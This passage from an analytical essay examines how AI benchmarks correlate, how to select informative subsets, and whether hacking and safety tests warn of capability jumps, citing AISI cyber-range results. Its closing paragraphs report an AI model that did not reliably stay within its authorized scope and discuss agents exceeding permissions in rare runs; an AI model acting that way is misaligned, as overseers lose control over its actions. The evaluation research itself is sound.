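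Including benchmarks of many difficulties also makes the index more precise, as Epoch AI notes, because a scoring error shifts the capability estimate more when a model is close to a perfect score. An error that turns 50% into 55% raises the estimate by 1 point, or less than a month of progress, while one that turns 94% into 99% raises it by 9 points, or about eight months.

Real models show the same staggered pattern. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest but only 19% on FrontierMath. The mock AIME therefore had little room left to measure further progress, while FrontierMath still had most of its range.

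Saturation also mattered in the dispute about Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the tests that people first used to compare the April version with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, so those tests could not show the gap between the two models. Two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, helped Epoch AI detect it. These two tests could easily have looked redundant in a correlation matrix of earlier models, and anyone who dropped them for that reason would have lost the tests that could still show the gap.

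This is a good argument for keeping some correlated benchmarks, but it applies only to benchmarks at different levels, and keeping them does not protect against shared errors. If developers tune their models for benchmarks in a way that adds 7 points to every apparent capability, all three alarms go off six months early but still a year apart, so the sequence looks normal.

The order of the alarms is also more trustworthy than the distances between them. Epoch's formula assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that some real benchmarks fit this curve better than others, and that the spacing of models on the scale depends on the assumption. Suppose progress slows while each new benchmark is only slightly harder than the last and covers a narrower range of ability.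 The slope parameter is supposed to correct for the narrower range, but it can do so only if the assumed shape is right. Otherwise, the slowdown could look like steady progress.

The essay concedes that the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture, since index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. The choice matters more for an alarm that depends on a change of pace, because such an alarm uses the distances between index values, which the assumed curve determines.

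### Hacking tests and the general index in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a test of whether a narrow group of benchmarks can give a warning that a general index doesn't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures progress by the length, in human expert time, of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

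Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate is fairly stable, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The size of the later jump is much less certain, because the test was nearly too easy for these models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five. These results show that the models can do tasks of that length, but not how much longer a task would have to be before they failed.

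Until then, hacking and general ability had advanced at similar rates. When Epoch AI launched its general index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon on software tasks. At the index's steady pace of 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results, close to its estimate of 4.7 months for hacking.

GPT-5.5 is the better of the two models for a comparison because it has both a general score and a hacking score. A straight line fitted to the eleven record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to March 2026 predicts a general score of about 159.4 for late April. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, almost exactly on trend. On an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, it was about three months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

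The difference is probably real, but the intervals for GPT-5.5's general score and for hacking overlap. The general-score interval runs from roughly two and a half months behind the trend to two months ahead, and it would be wider if it included error in the trend line.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead on the hacking index, with an interval from three to thirteen months. The same check is not possible for this model because it is not among the record-setting models in Epoch AI's general series. Anthropic's own version of the general index also rose more steeply with Mythos Preview, so the largest jump in hacking may have come partly from a jump in general ability. The case for a separate signal therefore depends more on the smaller jump by GPT-5.5.

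The two hacking measures are not independent either. Epoch's index includes AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which models break into a system to retrieve a hidden text, and AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The cyber ranges were one of four tests that contributed much of Mythos Preview's lead.

Epoch AI rescales each of its specialized indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices can't be used to compare long-run trends. If hacking had been improving twice as fast as everything else for years, the rescaling would hide it. A sudden jump by one model would still be visible, so the indices can be used for warnings of that kind.

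Even within hacking, Epoch AI distinguishes finding weaknesses in software from writing programs that exploit them. Its index mostly covers writing exploits, at which Mythos Preview clearly improved. Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses, so it looked at real discoveries. At 21 organizations, the number of serious weaknesses on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase looks like a second warning, but more searching would also have produced more discoveries, and Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their software with the model.

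The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had already run several AI tools on their code when Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and reported four others that were not real. Curl is only one program, but this result suggests that earlier models could already find much of what Mythos Preview found. A warning about the model's ability to exploit weaknesses was therefore better supported than a warning about its ability to find them, even though both concerned the same model and field.

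### A jump that correlation does not show

A hacking index can correlate almost perfectly with a general index and still give a separate warning. Suppose that both indices rise steadily by 14 points a year, and that a new model is released every three months for two years. Their correlation over the nine models is 1. If the ninth model is instead seven months ahead of trend on the hacking index but on trend on the general one, the correlation falls only to 0.98, even though the last increase on the hacking index is more than three times the usual size.

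It would be a mistake to drop the hacking index just because it has always matched the general one, since two years of shared growth would keep their correlation high even if they diverged once. However, an alarm based on changes in the index needs a threshold that allows for changes being noisier than levels.

A jump in a test score can also come from a gradual change in the model. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 90% of the time, it would complete the whole attack in 3% of runs. At 98% per step, it would complete the attack in 52% of runs. Real models can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but tests of long chains generally magnify small gains in reliability. A sudden rise in completed attacks is still important, because an attacker needs the whole chain to work, but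 it is weaker evidence that the model's underlying ability has jumped.

AISI's ranges could be ordered by difficulty during 2026. In May, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, a well-defended company network with no planted route for an attack. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's chief executive said the institute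 had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) summarizes AISI's long list of caveats. The models ran without their usual safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These conditions make the range easier than a well-defended real network. But if all three models faced the same set-up, the conditions don't explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

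Time and cost still distinguish the two models that solved the range. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Recording these figures lets a pass-or-fail test keep measuring progress for a while after every new model passes.

The December result confirms that hacking ability kept advancing quickly, but not that it pulled further ahead of general ability. If GPT-6 Astra was also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at everything else, one general improvement could explain all the gains. To distinguish these possibilities, we need to know how far GPT-6 Astra departed from the trend on each index, as with GPT-5.5.

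One episode shows that scores on tests of a dangerous skill can rise unusually fast while a general index stays on trend, but it does not show how often this happens. People examined hacking closely because Anthropic had announced a leap in it, and anyone who looks through many fields afterward will usually find one that is ahead of trend. Forecasts made beforehand avoid this selection. AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong, but because AISI made it before the test, the error is fair evidence that hacking ability advanced faster than specialists expected. A record of such forecasts across several fields, including those where nothing unusual happened, would give a first estimate of how often a specialized test gives a warning when the general index does not.

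## What an additional indicator contributes

In 2026, hacking tests provided a warning that a general index did not, although past correlations could have made them look redundant. An analyst can judge in advance whether a new benchmark is worth adding by measuring the share of its variance that the existing benchmarks cannot predict. This share is 1 − R², where R² is the share explained by the best linear prediction from the existing benchmarks. For example, if benchmark Y correlates at 0.8 with benchmark X, its contribution to a dashboard that already has X is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. A benchmark Z that correlates with neither contributes 100%.

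If all benchmarks correlate at ρ, then k existing ones predict this share of the next one's variance:

R² = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.7, the second benchmark contributes 51%, the third 42%, the sixth 36% and the fortieth 31%. The contribution falls quickly at first and then levels off just above 30%, the part of each benchmark's variance that it shares with no other.

### Regression and leaving one out

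An R² estimated by regression is biased upward if the same models are used for fitting and testing. With 51 models and eleven unrelated predictors, an ordinary regression would appear to explain about 22% of the variance by chance. In their study of 12 physical-task benchmarks, Navasardyan and Davtyan avoided this by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the regression to the rest and predicting its score. They also used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small so that a few unusual models cannot dominate the fit.

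The other eleven benchmarks predicted 73% of the variance in scores on Where2Place, which asks a model to point to a location in a picture, but only 32% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Each benchmark's contribution is the variance the others don't predict, which is 27% for Where2Place and 68% for RealWorldQA.

These contributions are not additive. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, both pointing tests, each look dispensable largely because their scores correlate at 0.86. Dropping both would remove most of what the suite measures about pointing. Two exact copies of a test would each contribute nothing, however important the skill they measure. The analyst therefore has to recompute the contributions after every removal.

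Sha and Zhao similarly removed benchmarks from the six-benchmark Open LLM Leaderboard and measured the change in the participation ratio. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ratio by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, the instruction-following test, changes it by 0.30, more than any other benchmark. The regression measure also shows that MMLU-Pro adds little, because its rank correlation of 0.96 with BBH means that BBH alone accounts for about 92% of the variance in MMLU-Pro's ranking.

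The change in the participation ratio is a poor measure of how much information a benchmark adds, though. Removing one of forty benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 changes the ratio by only about 0.001, even though a linear prediction from the other 39 leaves 31% of that benchmark's variance unexplained. The removal test is useful for finding the most distinctive benchmark in a small suite, but a change near zero does not show that a benchmark is worthless.

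Removing a redundant benchmark can also change an average score, because duplicates give one skill extra weight. Without MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's top model falls to fourth place, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models move by more than 100 places. In the physical-task suite, Navasardyan and Davtyan merged the two pointing tests into one column and did the same for another pair of near-duplicates. That moved 22 of the 51 models by at least three places in the overall ranking.

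### New information or noise

A test that scored models at random would contribute 100%, so a benchmark's high contribution may reflect noise rather than a skill that no other benchmark covers.

Reliability, the share of a benchmark's variance that would recur in a repeated measurement, makes it possible to separate the two. Independent errors increase the variance of each score but not the covariance between them, so they shrink the correlation. Psychologists reverse the effect with the correction for attenuation:

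corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose a new benchmark with a reliability of 0.6 has an observed correlation of 0.5 with an existing benchmark whose reliability is 0.8. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.5/√0.48, or about 0.72. The observed correlation implies that the new benchmark shares only 25% of its variance with the existing one, but most of the remaining 75% is due to measurement error in the two benchmarks rather than a new ability.

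| Part of the new benchmark's variance | Share |
|---|---|
| The existing benchmark predicts it | 25% |
| The existing benchmark would predict it if it had no error | 6% |
| Ability that the existing benchmark does not measure | 29% |
| Error in the new benchmark | 40% |

Doubling the number of questions in the new benchmark would raise its reliability to 0.75, the observed correlation to 0.56, and the share of new ability to 36%. A longer test can therefore be more informative even though its higher correlation makes it more redundant by the usual measure.

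To estimate reliability, analysts can split a test's questions into random halves and correlate the models' scores on the two. Because each half is shorter than the full test, analysts adjust the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.43, the reliability of the full test is about 0.6. This estimate accounts for errors from the choice of questions, but not for errors that affect both halves, such as those from a change of prompt.

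The corrected correlation is also uncertain. With 40 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.70, and the correction changes this to an interval from 0.32 to 1.01. Reliability estimates that are too low can also push a corrected correlation above 1. If the same test software introduced a shared error into both benchmarks' scores, the observed correlation may be too high even before the correction.

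Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise may explain why some of their benchmarks are hard to predict. The noise from the choice of questions can be roughly estimated from the published question counts. If a model solves a share p of n questions, this choice adds a variance of at most about p(1 − p)/n to its score. For RealWorldQA, which has 765 questions and an average score of 68%, this is at most 4% of the variance among models. For BLINK, a test of visual perception with 3,807 questions, it is less than 1%, although the other benchmarks cannot predict 62% of BLINK's variance. A shortage of questions therefore does not explain the difficulty, but differences in how people ran the tests could, because the table combines scores from developers and papers with 159 results that Navasardyan and Davtyan produced themselves.

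### Rules for choosing a small set

A developer who can run only a few benchmarks on each new model may want to predict the other scores from them. Smola compares four greedy rules for choosing those few. Each rule starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the benchmark that most increases some quantity, because checking every possible set would take too long.

| Rule | Quantity to increase | Benchmark added next |
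|---|---|---|
| Facility location | Each benchmark's highest correlation with a selected one, summed over all benchmarks | The one that most improves the best available stand-ins |
| Explained variance | Each benchmark's R² when predicted from all selected ones, summed over all benchmarks | The one that explains the most remaining variance |
| Entropy | The joint uncertainty of the selected scores | The one that the selected benchmarks predict worst |
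| Mutual information | What the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones | One that the selected benchmarks predict badly and the rest predict well |

Facility location is named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. It counts negative correlations as zero and considers only the single best stand-in for each benchmark, while explained variance uses the selected benchmarks in combination. Explained variance follows directly from the goal, because if the estimated correlations were exact, the set with the highest total explained variance would also give the most accurate linear predictions.

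The entropy calculation uses the determinant of the selected benchmarks' correlation matrix, which is the product of its eigenvalues. The determinant is 1 when the benchmarks are uncorrelated and close to 0 when two are near-duplicates, so maximizing it produces a varied set.

Smola illustrates the rules with seven imaginary benchmarks. Three are near-identical chemistry tests, two are only weakly related to chemistry, one is a slightly noisy average of those two, and one is an outlier that correlates with nothing. Facility location and explained variance first select a chemistry test, which represents the other two, and then the average, which represents both of its parts. Entropy also selects a chemistry test first, but then adds the outlier. Mutual information first selects the average, because it is the benchmark that the others predict best, and then two of the chemistry tests.

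On real data, Smola used some groups of models to choose benchmarks and others to test the predictions. The table gives the average R² with five selected benchmarks. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
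| Embedding models, 56 tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| Merged leaderboards, 114 benchmarks | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| Earlier BenchPress table, 49 benchmarks | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

The first two rules predict best when there is enough data to estimate the correlations. Facility location was not significantly worse than entropy, mutual information or random choice on any of the eleven matrices. But the advantage over random choice is small on MMLU, where almost any five subjects reveal a model's general level.

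On the merged leaderboards, selecting benchmarks by mutual information usually picks the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test graded by a language model, first. The other benchmarks together appear to predict 95% of the variance in that score. Alone, it predicts only 17% of the variance in the other benchmarks, compared with 53% for MMLU's astronomy test. A benchmark that is easy to predict is therefore not always a good predictor of the others.

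### The BenchPress subset

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose benchmarks more directly. At each step, they tried every remaining benchmark and kept the one that most reduced BenchPress's median error in predicting the other scores in their 133-benchmark table. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With these five scores for each model, the median error was 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, it was 4.55 points.

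Both figures are optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the sets using the same scores they used to measure the error, and they warn against reading the result as a test on new data. They also counted the five measured scores as predictions with zero error. These could make up as much as 16% of all the scores, in which case the median error of the actual predictions would be higher than 3.93.

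Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their chosen sets did clearly better than random ones and that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than the number. Smola's results cast doubt on this. On the earlier, smaller version of their table, none of the rules did significantly better than random choice for models not used in the selection. The R² expected there from explained variance was 0.76, but the actual R² was −0.085. The two studies used different prediction methods, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the evidence is too weak to treat the five benchmarks as a standard set. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

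### The outlier that the rules leave out

Reproducing a dashboard's scores with few evaluations requires benchmarks that resemble many others. If the dashboard must also warn when a skill improves, it needs the benchmark that resembles none, because no other score will change when the skill it measures improves.

These aims lead to different choices on the six-benchmark leaderboard. Sha and Zhao tried every set of four benchmarks and found that IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro best reproduce the full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.943. The set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, although they are near-duplicates, because the full ranking also counts their shared skill twice. When Sha and Zhao instead chose three benchmarks for their independence (IFEval, MATH and MuSR), tau fell to 0.837 and only five of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

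A rule that selects benchmarks by explained variance can leave out one that is unrelated to the rest. If an unrelated benchmark joins the forty that correlate at 0.7, selecting it adds exactly 1 to the total explained variance, because it explains all of its own variance and none of the others'. The first ordinary benchmark adds 20.1, the second 3.8, the third 1.8, the fourth 1.1 and the fifth 0.8. The rule therefore selects the unrelated benchmark fifth, and a developer who follows it but runs only four benchmarks would never run that one.

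Entropy would select the outlier second, and so would facility location in this uniform example, because a second ordinary benchmark would add only 0.3 to the facility-location total. Facility location delays an outlier mainly when the benchmarks form several clusters, as in Smola's example, because it first selects a representative for each cluster. Whether a rule leaves out an outlier depends on the budget and on how the other benchmarks cluster.

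The median error that BenchPress minimizes is even less sensitive to outliers. If every prediction for a benchmark with 20 of the table's 2,604 scores were wrong by 50 points, the overall median would hardly change. None of the four ten-benchmark sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos publish includes CyberGym, the test of finding software vulnerabilities, although it is in their table.

A selected set of benchmarks also covers only the skills that the analyst included when selecting it. When Smola left out a group of benchmarks during selection, such as one type of task for embedding models, the selected benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did.

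An analyst can include a critical test simply by choosing it before running the rule. Smola suggests starting the selection with any mandatory benchmarks, and facility location then fills the remaining places as usual. Another option is to give the critical test more weight in the total. In the example, a weight of 4 would move the outlier from fifth place to second. But the analyst must decide which skills are critical, because the correlation matrix contains no information about the harm a skill could do.

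### When score prediction fails

Even a well-chosen set of benchmarks may predict poorly for the strongest new models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the related problem of estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark by running it on at most 50 questions. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with detailed results for at least 84 models.

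The methods worked well when the new models came from the same pool as the earlier ones. One of the best methods, also one of the simplest, sampled questions at random and predicted the full score by regression on the earlier models' results. Its average error was 37% lower than that of the new model's plain average on the sampled questions. When the earlier models were weaker than the new ones, none of the existing methods consistently beat the plain average, which uses only the new model's own answers and so isn't affected by outdated patterns. A further method, which uses those answers to correct the regression, beat the plain average only modestly.

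This study concerns questions within a benchmark, so it does not directly show how well one benchmark predicts another. The results across benchmarks look better. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

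Part of that improvement occurs only because the revealed scores again count as zero error. For a model with 31 known scores, about the average in the table, revealing ten makes nearly a third of the errors zero. Only about a quarter of the real predictions then have errors below the reported median. The figure for one revealed score is less affected, but an error of 9.2 points is too large for most thresholds. In Smola's tests on later models, benchmarks chosen by facility location still predicted well, which is also somewhat encouraging, but the tests split each collection's models by date only once.

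Zeng and Papailiopoulos could partly identify BenchPress's weak predictions by training a second model to estimate each prediction's error from the disagreement between prediction methods and the amount of similar data in the table. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median actual error was 1.8 points. Scores were harder to predict on benchmarks that had widely spread scores, few results or no close correlation with any other benchmark. A newly created test of a dangerous skill is likely to have few results and no close correlation with other benchmarks.

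A predicted score assumes that the new model follows the pattern of earlier ones, so an evaluator who wants warning of a model that breaks the pattern has to run the test. The prediction is still useful as a baseline, because a large gap between the measured and predicted scores is a sign of a narrow jump.

The threshold model from the discussion of correlated warnings shows how much this helps. In that model, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate detects a gain of 2 standard deviations on a single benchmark 76% of the time. If the alarm instead uses the gap between the benchmark's score and the score predicted from the other thirty-nine benchmarks, differences in general ability mostly cancel. The same gain then equals 3.6 standard deviations of the gap, and the alarm detects it 99% of the time, or 98% with only five other benchmarks. A few redundant benchmarks can therefore make a specialized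 test much more sensitive, but the evaluator still has to run the specialized test.

### Safety tests that follow capability

A dashboard may include safety tests as well as ability tests, on the assumption that the two measure different things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) tested this assumption on models of the time, such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. They ran a principal component analysis on twelve capability benchmarks and used the first component, which explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models, as a capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

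The title "Safetywashing" refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark closely track general capability, a developer can raise them by training a larger model, without doing anything specific to safety.

The two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with the capability score, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Both correlations were almost the same when Ren and colleagues used training compute instead. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this standard MT-Bench was no more distinct from capability than another capability benchmark would be.

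One objection is that alignment and capability differ in principle, since a model's ability to do something is different from its willingness to do what people want. Ren and colleagues do not dispute the distinction, but they argue that the standard benchmarks fail to capture it because people prefer answers from smarter models. They seem right about these two tests, but that does not show that every measure of alignment must follow capability.

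Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. But with 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7, so a benchmark near that cutoff could be almost unrelated to capability or as closely related to it as a typical capability test. They note that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and an unreliable test would easily pass their check.

A strong negative correlation with capability means that more capable models are less safe on that measure, as might happen with a test of how much a model could help someone with harmful plans. Capability predicts scores on such a benchmark as well as it predicts scores on one with a positive correlation of the same size. The benchmark therefore adds little independent evidence, but it can still show when capability has reached a dangerous level.

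Navasardyan and Davtyan later used a similar method on robot-related skills. They estimated general ability from nine other benchmarks and found that this estimate correlated at 0.95 with the first component of the physical tests. Removing the effect of general ability from the scores lowered the average correlation between the physical tests from 0.49 to 0.25. General ability therefore accounts for roughly half of what these tests share, and a general index would miss the rest. The proportions may differ for safety tests, but the same calculation would work for them.

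### Measures of behaviour

Capability benchmarks record whether a model completes a task, while behavioural tests record how it works on the task. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* provides the broadest evidence on how closely the two are related. It analyzes records of 80 models working on 12 kinds of task, including software engineering and research. Another language model labelled each step, for example as planning or analysis, and a dictionary program counted words by type.

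The study began with 318 features and removed those that looked like noise. It kept a feature only if it gave similar values in random halves of a model's runs, distinguished models in similar ways on different tasks, and differed enough between models. Factor analysis reduced the remaining 79 features to six traits, two from the labelled actions and four from the wording.

| Trait | What a high score means | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
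|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Keeps stating what it will do next | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | −0.31 | −0.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its checks with positive interjections | −0.20 | −0.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "never" and "always" | −0.11 | −0.06 |

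Even planfulness shares only 14% of its variance with task success. If success is a fair measure of the general factor, the traits are therefore largely independent of that factor. But success is only a rough measure, because the models did not all attempt the same tasks. If its reliability were 0.5 and that of planfulness 0.9, correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation between them from 0.38 to 0.57.

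These traits don't necessarily signal danger just because they are independent of capability. The "responsible" trait measures polite and inclusive wording, not whether a model acts responsibly. It has a strong negative correlation with release date, which means that newer models tend to use less of this wording. Monitoring the trait for trends could therefore cause a false alarm.

The study does support watching what models do instead of asking them about themselves. The models' answers to personality questionnaires had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with the six traits. The correlation between self-reported extraversion and the energetic trait was 0.07. A questionnaire about caution or honesty may be just as uninformative about behaviour, although the study did not test this.

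Its filters would also remove some of the behaviour that matters most for safety. A dangerous action may be rare and occur on only one kind of task, so it would fail the tests for stability and consistency. The study analyzed at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness. A model that exceeded its permissions in 1% of runs would have about a 74% chance of never doing so in 30 runs. Because trait analysis measures typical differences between models, finding rare dangerous behaviour requires a separate search with many more runs or with situations designed to provoke it.

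In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A benchmark that counts solved tasks would not have recorded this problem, and might even have given such a model a higher score, since a model can solve a task by doing something it has no permission to do.
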